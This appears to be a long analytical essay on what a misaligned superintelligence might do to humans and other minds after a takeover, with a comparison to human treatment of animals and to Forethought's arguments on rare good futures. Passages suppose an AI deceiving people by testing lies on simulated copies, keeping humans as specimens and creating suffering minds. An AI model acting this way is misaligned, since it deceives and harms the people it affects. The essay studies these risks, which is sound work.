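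Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, another page of their book's online supplement, that people are hardly ever the most efficient way for a superintelligence to get something done. A human and an AI playing chess together now do worse than the AI alone, and doctors who use AI to make diagnoses often do worse than the AI alone. If an AI wanted a variety of opinions, it could design minds that differ from one another more than people do and use less energy. This argument is strongest for intellectual work. It is weaker for physical work just after a takeover, when an AI might have plenty of intelligence but too few machines.

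Trade wouldn't necessarily protect humanity after that, though some people hope it would. According to the economic principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, but the principle doesn't guarantee that the weaker party earns enough to live on. If the land that feeds a worker could support machines that produce more, an AI that controls the land gains by replacing the worker.

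An AI might also use people as a source of information about what aliens are like, since humans are the only technological species anyone has observed. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik mentions that an AI might take samples, save specimens and do laboratory experiments before it destroyed life on Earth. It would need only some people, whom it might freeze or keep as laboratory animals, and it could discard them once it had recorded all the useful information. Scanning brains might take more resources than a young AI has, which would be a reason to keep some bodies for longer.

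To study human psychology, an AI could find simulated copies of people more useful than the people themselves. If it wanted to deceive someone, it could try a thousand versions of a lie on a simulation of that person and use the one that works best. Each copy might exist for only a few minutes, in whatever situation the AI wanted to study. This knowledge is most valuable while people still have power. Later it would matter mainly if the AI had to deal with other civilizations that resembled ours.

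Unlike these reasons, bargaining has no obvious point at which it stops applying. An indifferent AI might keep people because someone else cares about them and will offer something in return. Greenblatt mentions trade with aliens that the AI eventually meets, and acausal trade, in which agents that can't communicate each do something for the other because they predict that the other will do the same. The other party could offer little, since sparing people takes so few resources.

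The reader who expected praise from low-fidelity humans sees a 5 to 10 percent chance that aliens would provide such a reason. The aliens would have to be kind in a very specific way, regretting the loss of humanity even if they could create a trillion happy beings elsewhere for the same price. Greenblatt had already answered this objection by arguing that a tiny fraction of aliens willing to pay would be enough, even if most had better uses for their money.

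*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* proposes that humanity itself could be the buyer. If people ever build an aligned superintelligence and spread through the universe, they could simulate many societies that are about to build powerful AI, and reward the simulated AIs that spare their makers. An AI that has just taken over can't be sure that it isn't in one of these simulations. Suppose that sparing people loses it a billionth of its resources, and that the reward would be worth a thousandth of them. Sparing people then pays if the probability of being in such a simulation is more than

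$$\frac{10^{-9}}{10^{-3}} = 10^{-6}.$$

This works only if the AI takes the possibility seriously and wants whatever the simulators can offer. Our descendants, or someone like them, must also have reason to spend resources on the rescue.

The condition people were kept in would depend on the buyer. Some buyers might insist that people live on a pleasant planet, while others might accept stored brain scans. An AI that didn't expect to meet a buyer for a million years would have no reason to keep anyone awake in the meantime. Hostile bargaining would be worse, because an AI that could sell people's safety could also threaten to harm them.

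Greenblatt puts the chance of human extinction after a takeover at only about 25 percent, but many of the AIs he has in mind care slightly about people. If an AI had all the power, didn't care about people and had no outside incentive to keep them alive, he expects that everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. The part of premise 1 about living people therefore holds up fairly well. The exceptions are a period of perhaps several years after the takeover and the case in which the AI expects something in return for keeping people alive.

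### Minds that suffer as a by-product

There is no equally good argument that an indifferent AI would leave out suffering. Building paperclip factories in millions of galaxies requires workers, engineers and scientists, and some of these might be able to suffer. Tomasik calls such minds suffering subroutines. Sotala and Gloor explain how they could arise:

1. The AI builds large numbers of simpler agents, such as worker robots or programs that solve scientific problems.
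2. These agents have to avoid damage and change course when something goes wrong. Pain does this for animals, and since evolution came up with it, it may be the simplest solution.
3. If agents that feel pain are even slightly more efficient, the AI builds them, because their pain doesn't affect its score.
4. The AI makes as many copies as its projects need.

Such workers might feel very little joy to make up for their pain. Sotala and Gloor cite the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as running away, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build an individual's skills and friendships. An AI that gives its workers everything they need for their jobs may benefit from the specific responses but have little use for play and exploration.

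Step 2 is the weakest. Evolution can only modify existing animals a little at a time, so pain may have evolved because it was easy to reach from earlier designs. An engineer starting from scratch has more options. The philosopher David Pearce has suggested minds that feel only different degrees of bliss and respond to a decrease in bliss as we respond to pain. Gloor also says it is unclear whether workers would perform best if they sometimes suffered.

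Turning off physical pain might not prevent suffering. Tomasik imagines a robot that has disabled its own pain and fear to fight better. It might still find losing its head extremely distressing, because it could no longer help achieve the AI's goals.

But Tomasik also gives a reason to expect few such minds. Setting up factories on unfamiliar planets takes flexible intelligence, but running them may not. The best factory might consist of simple machines that repeat the same movements, with few accidents and no hunger or predators. He quotes the philosopher Susan Schneider's point that people need conscious attention mainly for new tasks. An experienced driver on a familiar road hardly needs it, and a superintelligence might find almost everything familiar. Tomasik doesn't accept all of her argument, but he thinks most of a paperclip maximizer's physical activity might be fairly mechanical.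 Some AIs would value things that need constant, varied computation, and their futures could contain many more minds. The same might be true of futures that people controlled.

Bostrom describes another source of suffering, mind crime, in which an AI simulates people in enough detail that the simulations are conscious, tests how they react to various situations, and then deletes them. If an AI tested each of 1,000 messages on copies of a million people, and each test took an hour of the copy's time, the copies would live through a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. The harm would stop once the AI had learned what it wanted, and an AI that could predict people from a rougher model wouldn't need conscious copies.

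Simulations of evolution could be much larger. An AI might want to know how often intelligent life arises and whether it should expect to meet any, so it might simulate the history of many planets. If these simulations were detailed enough, they would repeat hundreds of millions of years of wild animal suffering.

Tomasik doubts that an AI could simulate planets exactly. Today's supercomputers contain vastly more atoms than a protein, yet they take far longer to work out how it folds than the protein takes to fold. A superintelligence would do better, but a computer smaller than a planet probably couldn't reproduce all of that planet's physics. An AI with a billion planets to use as computers could then simulate at most about a billion others, so it would have to simplify. The simplified simulations might still contain minds, because the AI might model the rocks roughly and the organisms,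 which it wants to study, in detail.

How much detail the AI needs depends on what shapes a civilization's history. If climate, geography and resources mostly determine what becomes of a civilization, a rough model may be enough. If small accidents matter, the AI may need many detailed simulations. Tomasik expects it to need them, partly because of what Stephen Wolfram calls computational irreducibility, the idea that the only way to find out what some systems do is to go through every step.

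The last source of suffering is conflict. Gloor points out that AIs expanding from different planets could meet, and one of them might be building a civilization of happy beings. They might compromise, or they might fight over resources. A war could harm the beings who already lived there and any soldiers that could suffer, and either side might create minds just to threaten to harm them. An AI that never met anyone else would have no reason to fight or make such threats.

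### Goals that are easy to satisfy

In all of these cases, the suffering comes from what the AI does to reach its goal, not from the goal itself. Gloor, who credits the idea to Carl Shulman, concludes that the paperclip maximizer may be one of the better indifferent AIs, because every computer it builds for science uses material that could have become paperclips. A "paperclip protector", whose only goal is to keep a single paperclip safe, has no other use for the universe, so it can run any simulation that makes the paperclip even slightly safer.

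Suppose each AI has 100 units of resources and spends $x$ of them on research. The research succeeds to a degree $x/(x+1)$, so one unit gets it halfway to perfection and nine units get it 90 percent of the way. The maximizer's output is the resources it has left, multiplied by how well it can use them:

$$(100 - x)\,\frac{x}{x+1}.$$

This is highest when $x$ is about 9. The protector cares only about $x/(x+1)$, which keeps rising with $x$, so it uses all 100 units for research. It does 11 times as much research as the maximizer and could create 11 times as much suffering in the process.

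The same may be true of an AI whose only goal is a high reward signal. It could set its reward to the maximum with very few resources, but Gloor notes that it might still colonize other galaxies for protection and research. He therefore thinks people who want to prevent suffering should pay particular attention to AI systems that learn from rewards.

The argument assumes that protecting a paperclip takes a lot of thinking, and that the thinking involves minds. A protector might instead rely on physical defenses, such as thicker walls. Gloor adds that protectors may be easier to bargain with, because they lose little by using most of their resources for someone else's goal. A protector might therefore make paperclips as part of a deal with a paperclip maximizer.

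Goals that refer to people could lead to the same kind of suffering. An AI that maximizes happiness would prefer workers that don't suffer, but it might not wait until it could build them. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in colonizing space loses $10^{14}$ potential lives. An AI that took this number literally might use suffering robots to start sooner. Gloor suggests that an AI willing to cooperate with people who prioritize preventing suffering could avoid most of this suffering, perhaps by giving up no more than 15 percent of the happy lives it would otherwise create.

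### Incidental and optimized suffering

A simple formula helps to compare these by-products with suffering that an AI creates on purpose:

$$S = R \times f \times i.$$

Here $R$ is the amount of resources the AI uses to run minds, $f$ is the share of those minds that suffer, and $i$ is the average intensity of their suffering. An AI that maximizes suffering raises $f$ and $i$ as high as it can. An indifferent AI may have a large $R$, but it has no reason to raise $f$ or $i$ beyond what its work requires.

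A small number of minds optimized for suffering can still suffer less in total than a large number that suffer incidentally. Suppose that all minds need the same resources and that the intensity of suffering runs from 0 to 100, where 1 is mild but constant stress.

- An indifferent AI controls $10^{18}$ stars and uses a thousandth of them to run minds. One percent of these minds suffer, at intensity 1. The total is $10^{15} \times 0.01 \times 1 = 10^{13}$.
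- A sadistic AI controls a billion stars and uses all of them for torment at intensity 100. The total is $10^{9} \times 1 \times 100 = 10^{11}$.

The indifferent AI creates 100 times as much suffering as the sadistic AI. The sadistic AI would create as much if it had $10^{11}$ stars, or about one galaxy. With all $10^{18}$ stars, it would create $10^{20}$ units of suffering, ten million times as much as the indifferent AI.

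Adding up suffering in this way is controversial. Sotala and Gloor describe a common view that no number of minor pains can be worse than torture. Someone who holds this view would consider the sadistic AI's billion stars worse than any amount of mild stress. Under this view, the important question about an indifferent AI is whether any of its minds are in agony, however few.

### Tomasik's doubt

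In his near-miss essay on the Reducing Suffering website, Tomasik doubts that an AI with nearly human values would cause more suffering overall than an indifferent one. An AI with nearly human values might have learned enough to avoid the worst agonies, such as torture or being eaten alive, while an indifferent AI would have no reason to avoid them.

The formula implies that Tomasik's doubt is much stronger for goals that are easy to satisfy. Suppose a near-miss AI fills all $10^{18}$ stars with minds that suffer at intensity 1, for total suffering of $10^{18}$. The indifferent AI in the previous example would create only $10^{15}$, even if its suffering minds suffered at intensity 100, because it uses so few of its resources to run minds. But a paperclip protector that used everything for simulations, with one mind in a hundred in agony, would reach $10^{18} \times 0.01 \times 100 = 10^{18}$,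 the same as the near miss.

In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik instead compares a typical rogue AI with one inspired by human values, using numbers he calls made up. Negative numbers stand for expected suffering, in arbitrary units.

| Source | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
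| Extreme projects that people would consider crazy | −10 | not listed |
| Simulations valued for their own sake | not listed | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | not listed | −15 |
| Wild animals, real and simulated | not listed | −3.2 |
| Making the physical universe larger or longer-lasting | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | not listed | +50 |

Human empathy makes experiments less painful in these estimates, but people also want things that a typical rogue AI doesn't. They might run violent games with conscious monsters, or simulate a party without caring about the insects that spiders are eating on the ceiling. Tomasik also sees sadists as a problem, because he thinks people are both more empathetic and more sadistic than most AIs would be.

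The columns add up to −210 for the rogue AI and −228.2 for the human-inspired one. This difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty and depends on a few very speculative entries. Leaving out simulations that people value for their own sake would make the rogue AI worse, at −210 against −128.2. Leaving out the possibility of enlarging the universe would make it much better, at −110 against −158.2. Tomasik also notes that an AI whose goal is to minimize something, such as cancer, might aim to shrink the universe, which could change the rogue AI's −100 for enlarging it to +50.

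These numbers show that someone who knows the arguments well and cares mainly about suffering didn't regard the indifferent future as close to zero. They leave out optimized suffering caused by a reversed goal, and they can't show which AI is worse.

### Whether digital minds could suffer

Most of this suffering would take place in computers, so it matters whether software can suffer. The beginner's guide from the Center on Long-Term Risk says some theories of consciousness allow it, depending on how the mind works, but philosophers disagree.

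In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, Leighton and Veldran (2026) argue that policymakers should already consider the risk that misaligned AI could use humans as resources or cause suffering as a side effect of other goals. They also expect that people who misuse AI, or an AI that faithfully adopts flawed human values, might create digital suffering as a by-product. Philosophers have raised the related concern that, if some AI systems had moral interests, developers who deceive, retrain or delete them to make them safe could be mistreating them. This work gives reasons for caution, but it doesn't establish that any digital mind can suffer.

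Whether premise 1 holds depends on what can suffer. If only biological brains can, worker programs and simulated animals add no suffering, and an indifferent AI's future would contain almost none once living creatures were gone. Digital utopias and digital hells would also contain no happiness or suffering, so the best and worst outcomes would have to involve living bodies. If very simple programs can suffer, even a monotonous paperclip factory might contain an astronomical amount of suffering. As Sotala and Gloor point out, the simpler the processes that can suffer, the more likely an AI is to create them unintentionally.

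An intermediate possibility is that suffering requires something more elaborate, such as a particular kind of self-model. Worker robots might then feel nothing, while accurate simulations of people would probably suffer. This possibility is the most favourable to the structural claim, because an AI whose goals refer to human-like minds would build many of them on purpose, while an indifferent AI would build them only when it needed to know something about them.

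Premise 1 is therefore most defensible as a claim about humans, because an indifferent optimizer has no lasting reason of its own to keep people alive, although somebody else might give it one. As a claim about all minds, the premise is unproven and may be badly wrong. A claim about the intensity of suffering is safer if it concerns the average, since an indifferent AI doesn't try to make suffering more intense or more common than its work requires, though some of that work could still require agony.

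This keeps indifferent futures far from the worst possible outcome, but it doesn't justify valuing them at zero when comparing AI designs. In the first numerical example, a human-referring goal that was usually flawed had an average value of −20, which made it worse than an indifferent goal worth 0. If worker minds and simulations lowered the indifferent goal's value to −30, the human-referring goal would be the better choice.

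## How people treat the animals they love, use and ignore

Nobody has observed a superintelligence, but we have one large record of how a powerful species treats weaker ones, which is how humans treat animals. People value companion animals for themselves, farmed animals for what they produce, and some wild animals as members of a species worth saving. They hardly think about the rest. If the structural claim holds for animals too, the animals that people's goals refer to should have both the best and the worst lives, and the ignored animals should mostly disappear.

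By weight, most of the world's mammals and birds are animals that people keep. Livestock and pets make up 59 percent of the weight of all mammals, humans 36 percent, and wild mammals 5 percent, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). Cattle alone weigh more than all humans. Poultry make up about 71 percent of the weight of all birds, although estimates for wild birds vary so much that the share could be anywhere from 56 to 86 percent.

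Greenspoon and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals together. People and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. Wild mammals have fallen to about 60 million, according to the Weizmann Institute, where Greenspoon works.

### Companions

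People's love for their pets is the clearest case of a final goal that refers to animals. Someone who loves a dog wants that particular dog to be well, and wouldn't swap it for a machine that was equally good at fetching sticks. Many pets have regular food, shelter and medical care, which no wild animal can count on.

Fewer animals are loved than the totals suggest. Our World in Data cites estimates of about 987 million dogs and 600 million cats worldwide, but the dog figure includes feral dogs, and other common estimates for dogs are between 700 and 900 million. A street dog may benefit very little from people's love of dogs.

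People also hurt animals they love. Breeders have selected pugs and French bulldogs for flat faces that buyers find appealing, and many of these dogs struggle to breathe, though their owners may be devoted to them. The breeders were optimizing for appearance, a proxy that didn't include the dog's ability to breathe.

Tomasik's Reducing Suffering essay on near misses gives the further example of mercy release, a tradition among Buddhists of freeing animals that would otherwise die. It began with spontaneous rescues but has become a business in which people buy animals specifically to release them. Trappers catch animals to supply the buyers and often keep them in appalling conditions, and the release may injure or kill them. In one case, Buddhist organizations ordered birds in bulk from retailers, and hunters waited to catch the freed birds and start again.

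Mercy releases are a case where concern for animals has caused harm, since nobody would pay for them if nobody cared about animals. Tomasik still presumes that human concern for animals today prevents more suffering than it causes, though he thinks a future near miss could reverse this.

### Farmed animals

People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The total rose by about 1.85 percent that year, while the human population grew by 0.87 percent. Most were chickens, at more than 200 million a day according to Our World in Data's *How many animals get slaughtered every day*. Ducks came second, with 4.2 billion in the year, more than pigs, sheep and cattle combined.

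Official statistics record fish only by weight, so the number killed is very uncertain, though it is certainly at least hundreds of millions a day. The advocacy outlet Sentient Media estimates that 211 to 339 million farmed fish and 3 to 6 billion wild fish are killed a day. The distinction between farmed and wild matters because people control a farmed fish's whole life but usually only the end of a wild one's.

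About 99 percent of livestock in the United States live on factory farms, as do most farmed animals worldwide, according to Our World in Data (2024). Farmers typically take calves from their mothers shortly after birth, which distresses both. They commonly castrate piglets and cut off their tails without anaesthetic. Chickens grow so fast that after six weeks many struggle to stand and spend most of their time lying down.

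Few farmers want any of this for its own sake. *An argument for why the future may be good* (West, 2017) describes how conditions for chickens got worse. Farmers once had to let the birds outside some of the time to prevent vitamin D deficiency. Synthetic vitamins let farmers keep them indoors for life, and antibiotics let farmers pack them closely together. West puts the average chicken's space at 67 square inches, about two thirds of a sheet of paper. Farmers had given the birds daylight only because it kept them productive, and stopped when vitamins did the same job more cheaply.

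Crowding animals can earn a farmer more money even when it makes each animal less productive. Suppose a shed can hold either 10,000 comfortable hens that earn $10 each, or 20,000 crowded hens that earn $7 each because more of them fall ill. The crowded shed earns $140,000 instead of $100,000, so a farmer who cares only about earnings will crowd the hens.

The research group Forethought argues in *No Easy Eutopia* that the suffering from animal farming may be enough to outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the last few centuries. That depends on how much a chicken can suffer and how much its suffering counts, but so many chickens are farmed that even a small weight per bird adds up to a large total.

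### Wildlife, protected and unnoticed

People who protect wildlife usually care more about a species than about each animal in it. Their efforts often work. The number of wild tigers has risen by more than 70 percent in 15 years, according to Pilcher's (2026) article on the latest *Living Planet Report* from the conservation organization WWF. The sei whale population has roughly tripled since the 1970s, and the Arabian oryx, which had died out in the wild, now numbers more than 1,200 mature animals, according to Nitnaware (2026), in *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery*.

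A tiger conservation programme can succeed while individual tigers starve or die slowly of infected wounds. Conservation resembles the headcount goal in the earlier 100-unit example, except that people mostly leave the animals to look after themselves. An AI that valued humanity as a species might likewise be content with a stable population, and might alter it as people would alter nature.

Wild vertebrates as a whole have done badly. The Living Planet Index, which follows 35,803 populations of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians, shows an average decline of 73 percent between 1970 and 2022. Ritchie (2026), in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations*, warns that this doesn't mean 73 percent of wild animals have gone. Half of the populations shrank, 43 percent grew and 7 percent were stable. The index is a weighted geometric mean, which makes steep declines count heavily.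 Leaving the weights aside, if one population grows by half and another falls by 95 percent, the average change is

$$\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.05} - 1 \approx -0.73,$$

a decline of 73 percent, although one of the two populations is thriving.

The index leaves out invertebrates, which include most of the animals that hardly anyone thinks about. The first worldwide assessment of freshwater mussels and snails classed 44 percent as threatened, according to Tierwelt's *Rote Liste* (2026). By July 2026, the international Red List had covered 175,909 species across all groups and classed almost 50,000 as threatened, according to Infobae's *Ya son casi 50.000 las especies amenazadas en la Lista Roja* (2026). *Circling the drain* (2022) counts a little under 700 vertebrate species recorded as extinct, or extinct in the wild, over the last 520 years. Many more small invertebrates have undoubtedly died out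 without anyone recording it. Based on the documented cases, WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026) estimates that species are going extinct at least 100 times as fast as they did before humans.

Some of these losses had causes other than indifference. Greenspoon and colleagues found that the total weight of wild marine mammals has fallen by about 70 percent since the 1850s, though only about 2 percent of their species have died out. Whalers had a use for whales but no reason to keep them alive, because another crew could kill any whale they spared.

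Ignored animals don't have neutral lives either, since hunger, parasites and predators still hurt them. When people turn a forest into a soya field, they remove both good lives and miserable ones, and nobody knows which were more common. The record therefore supports the idea that the powerful crowd out those they ignore, but it doesn't show that the lives of those who remain are neutral.

### Use and affection compared

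The best-treated and worst-treated animals are both part of human plans. Well-kept dogs and broiler chickens exist because people wanted them to, and few wild animals are as secure as the dogs or as confined as the chickens. This seems to fit the claim that futures that attend to humans contain both the best and worst outcomes.

But the claim is about final goals, and by the earlier test most people's goals don't refer to farmed animals. If the chickens had lived differently but every chicken dinner had the same taste, price and nutritional value, nothing would change for a shopper who cares only about dinner. Farming chickens for this shopper is what an indifferent optimizer does when minds are useful to it.

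Farming is therefore evidence against the part of premise 1 that says indifference produces little suffering. It also weakens the middle form of the claim, at least by analogy, because the largest known amount of suffering that people cause animals comes from goals that aren't about animals. The best treatment fits the claim better, since animals seldom get medical care, company and a comfortable old age unless somebody wants them to have these things.

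Misguided affection is a much smaller problem than use. Slaughter figures count deaths per year, while pet figures count animals alive at one time, so they aren't directly comparable. But if farmed land animals lived for only six weeks on average, about 10 billion would be alive at any moment. That is more than six times the estimated number of dogs and cats, most of which don't have painful inherited traits.

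Deliberate cruelty also accounts for little of the total. Sotala and Gloor note that animal cruelty was a public entertainment in the Middle Ages, and some people still enjoy hurting animals. But West knows of no large group that tries to make farmed animals suffer more, while many shoppers pay extra for products they believe are less cruel. People have never used resources on the scale of the meat industry's solely to cause pain, so we can't tell from the record how bad that would be.

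Three differences between people and AI limit the comparison.

- People have some sympathy for animals. An AI without any would have no reason to ban the cruellest practices or pay extra for gentler ones.
- People can't yet replace most farm animals cheaply. A superintelligence could probably replace human workers within years, so it might use them for a much shorter time.
- People aren't single-minded optimizers. They have many conflicting goals and leave some land alone out of laziness or love of nature, so wildlife survives that an optimizer would clear away.

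The first difference suggests that an indifferent AI would treat people worse than people treat livestock. The second suggests that it would do so only briefly, and the third suggests that it would leave less room for anyone it had no use for. The record of how people treat animals isn't enough to determine how these differences would balance.

### If something cheaper replaced the animals

The main reply to the example of farming is that the suffering depends on a temporary lack of technology. West had expected a bad future until 2014, when an acquaintance persuaded him that people are "not evil, just lazy", and cause suffering when that is the easiest way to get something. The most efficient methods don't seem to involve suffering, so better technology should move people away from it. Trucks replaced horses and mules, machines reduced the demand for slaves, and meat grown from cells could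 replace chickens. People will also make a small effort to avoid cruelty, and technology reduces the effort needed.

The examples are real, but they don't show that suffering itself is inefficient. Trucks replaced horses because horses get tired and need feeding, and would have replaced them even if horses felt nothing. One commenter on West's post pointed out that the easiest way to make a realistic game might be to fill it with conscious characters. West agreed that his argument weakens the more uses there are for consciousness, and for suffering in particular.

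Even a cheap substitute for meat might not end animal farming. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* accepts an 80 percent chance that advanced AI leads to meat grown from cells, but gives only a 40 percent chance that such meat, or some other method that doesn't use living beings, would then supply most of the market, for a combined chance of 32 percent. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, whose estimates the post disputes, gave 70 percent for the second step, for a combined 56 percent. Both estimates are guesses, and the lower one assumes that humans as we know them still exist.

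The lower estimate rests on the argument that the robots and biology that make cultivated meat cheap would also make ordinary meat cheap. If a year's supply of one costs a rich person $10 and the other $10.25, people will buy whichever they prefer, and only 13 percent of today's consumers would choose cultivated meat. One commenter replied that producers might switch anyway to avoid disease outbreaks and slaughterhouses. Another argued that a company mining Venus would send robots, which don't eat meat.

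The post also gives a more hopeful reason to expect change. When people are rich enough, treating farm animals well will take a negligible share of their income, so they may choose to do it. But it concedes that there are already very cheap improvements that nobody makes.

If an AI kept people as a means to an end, a cheaper substitute could end their mistreatment, but it would also remove the AI's reason to keep them. When farmers replaced their mules with tractors, they stopped overworking mules, but they also stopped breeding them. If cultivated meat replaced chickens, most of the next 10 billion chickens would never hatch. Preventing lives that are worse than not existing is an improvement, but it creates no good lives. The end of slavery led to something better because freed people could support themselves and claim rights from others who could recognize them. People whom an AI no longer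 needed would have neither advantage if it controlled all the land and didn't care about their claims.

The dispute over cultivated meat also shows when a substitute would fail to end the use of minds. Shoppers who want only a cheap, tasty dinner will switch, but those who insist that dinner come from a real animal will not, however good the copy. Their goal refers to animals, though it needn't include any concern for how the animals live. Likewise, an AI that wanted its work done by real people could keep them working indefinitely, even after machines could do the work better.

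## Whether the best and the worst outcomes have to be aimed at

Hardly anyone wants chickens to suffer, yet billions of them do, so an outcome can be very bad without anyone aiming at it. Premises 3 and 4 are only about the extremes. Under premise 3, the best outcomes occur only if some agent aims at them, and under premise 4, the worst occur only if someone's goals single out minds like ours. Both premises depend on how rare the extremes are. If one reachable future in ten were about as good as the best, an AI with an unrelated goal could easily reach one by chance. If only one in a trillion were that good, the AI would almost certainly not reach one unless something steered it there.

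### How small the target is

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of Forethought argue that very good futures are a small target. They call a future the best feasible if it is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and mostly great if it has at least half that value, with extinction counted as zero. A future has half the value of the best feasible future if getting it for certain is as good as a 50% chance of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction.

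This is a demanding standard. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, on an Earth whose nature has recovered. Anyone who denies that this future is mostly great must think the coin toss is better than a guarantee of this future. Forethought concedes that this isn't intuitive, but argues that such a future could still miss most of the value that was possible. People might stay in one solar system when they could have reached billions of galaxies, or treat digital minds much less well than they could. They might also be wrong about what makes a life good. They could create blissful machines with no freedom or growth when those matter, or rich and striving lives when only bliss matters.

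One flaw can remove most of a future's value if that value is the product of several factors. Suppose six factors each run from 0 to 1, and a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is 0.02. Raising the 0.03 to 0.9 would bring the product to 0.64.

Forethought's toy model has $N$ independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The value of the future is

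$$V = x_1 x_2 \cdots x_N,$$

and since the factors are independent, the mean of $V$ is the product of their means, or $2^{-N}$. With five factors, the mean is about 0.03. Three quarters of futures score below 0.034, and only one in a thousand scores above 0.48. The 99.99th percentile is about 0.64, so a mostly great future needs a score of 0.32, and about 0.6 percent of futures reach it.

Nearly all of this comes from the multiplication. If the value of a future were the average of the same five factors, 62 percent of futures would have at least half the best feasible value. Some factors clearly multiply. For example, a total utilitarian, who adds up everyone's wellbeing, multiplies the number of lives by how good they are on average. It is less clear that a future of happy, free clones would lose most of its value for lack of variety. The factors also may not be independent. A society wise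 enough to treat digital minds well would probably get other things right too, which would make very good futures more common than in the model.

Forethought's second argument is about resources. If twice as many happy lives are twice as good, a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible, because Forethought counts 20 billion galaxies within reach. People would also have to use those galaxies in almost exactly the right way, since the best experiences seem far better than ordinary good ones. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

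Someone who thinks value levels off once a civilization is large enough doesn't need all those galaxies for a near-best future, but may still count few futures as near-best. Suppose good is capped at +1 and bad at −1, and one star system of happy people is worth +0.5 while one of misery is worth −0.5. If a civilization fills $10^{22}$ stars with happiness, except for one that contains only misery, the good is worth almost +1 and the bad −0.5, so the total is only about 0.5.

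The target becomes large if the upper limit on value is low and people subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit. Forethought considers this combination implausible, partly because a tiny change in the balance of good and bad across millions of galaxies could then turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly perfect one. But the combination fits what many people would say about the common-sense utopia. Premise 3 is weaker for them, because many different futures would be about as good as they think a future can be.

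### Who has to aim

An outcome that few possible futures contain can still be likely if people try hard enough to bring it about. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers looked for those shapes. Likewise, the future could be very good if most people with power came to agree on what was best and wanted to achieve it.

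Forethought thinks such wide agreement is unlikely. People with different values agree on the importance of health and wealth largely because these help with almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of both, they will have to decide what to use them for, and their choices may diverge, just as two people who set off from the same place in different directions are still close together after ten metres but may be far apart after 100 miles.

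Wealth would not necessarily make people more generous. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, but they give away about $50 billion a year.

A compromise is more promising. If most people want the common-sense utopia and a small minority wants as many happy lives as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted, because the majority has little use for distant galaxies. If two groups each wanted to fill the universe with a different kind of mind, neither could gain much from a deal. Threats could also ruin the outcome, especially if some bad things take far fewer resources to produce than the good things needed to offset them.

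MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survives, would on average have less than 1 percent of the value it could have. These arguments moved him close to 10 percent, and after more analysis he settled on 5 to 10 percent. His greater optimism doesn't count against premise 3, since in both hopeful cases somebody is trying to bring about the best future. But the compromise shows that whoever is trying doesn't have to be the most powerful agent.

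Premise 3 would be false only if the best outcome could come about without anyone aiming at it. Forethought thinks this would be an extraordinary coincidence unless something explained it, and considers two possible explanations. The first is self-interest. The world became far richer over the last few centuries, though hardly anyone was trying to enrich the whole world, because people who trade for their own benefit also benefit others. Similarly, if everyone who had the best experiences recognized them as the best, people might fill the future with them by seeking them for themselves.

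But self-interest gives people no reason to create additional happy lives that don't benefit them, and it may give them a reason to create digital servants whose lives are bad. The best experiences may also be possible only for minds very unlike ours. A human can't find out what it is like to be a bat and still be human, and people seeking better lives for themselves might not care about bliss that only another kind of being could feel.

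The other explanation is that some things are both useful and good in themselves. Almost any powerful agent will gather knowledge and build impressive machines. If knowledge has value of its own, even a paperclip maximizer's future is worth a little more than zero. It would still fall far short of the best future, because the maximizer will stop learning when more knowledge no longer gets it more paperclips.

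Premise 3 therefore holds up well for anyone who thinks the best futures are rare, though it needs one amendment, because a process that selects for something can reach a small target as well as an agent can. Flight, for example, evolved more than once without any agent aiming at it, because animals that could fly left more descendants. No known process would select for the best possible future in this way, but the same amendment causes more trouble for premise 4.

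### When quality can be negative

Forethought's toy model can explain why most futures miss the best outcomes, but it can't represent the worst ones. Every factor in the model is at least 0, so no future can be worse than extinction.

A small change makes room for it. This version is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let $q$ be the quality of experience, from −1 for the worst to +1 for the best, and let four other factors, such as the number of minds and how long they last, still run from 0 to 1. The value is

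$$V = q \, x_1 x_2 x_3 x_4.$$

| Score on each of the four other factors | $q = -1$ | $q = 0$ | $q = +1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.06 | 0 | +0.06 |
| 0.7 | −0.24 | 0 | +0.24 |
| 0.9 | −0.66 | 0 | +0.66 |

Raising each of the four factors from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the best future about ten times as good and the worst about ten times as bad, and only the sign of $q$ determines which one people get. An AI that can reach more galaxies, keep its civilization going for longer and fit more minds into each computer can create more of whatever it has chosen to fill the universe with, whether that is good or bad.

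The symmetry of the table depends on which factors go into it. A hell is worse if it contains more minds or lasts longer. A utopia may also need freedom and variety, but a hell is no less bad if its victims have no freedom or are all alike. Suppose two of the four factors are freedom and variety, and they affect only good futures. With each factor at 0.9, the best future is still worth $0.9^4 = +0.66$, but the worst is now worth $-0.9^2 = -0.81$.

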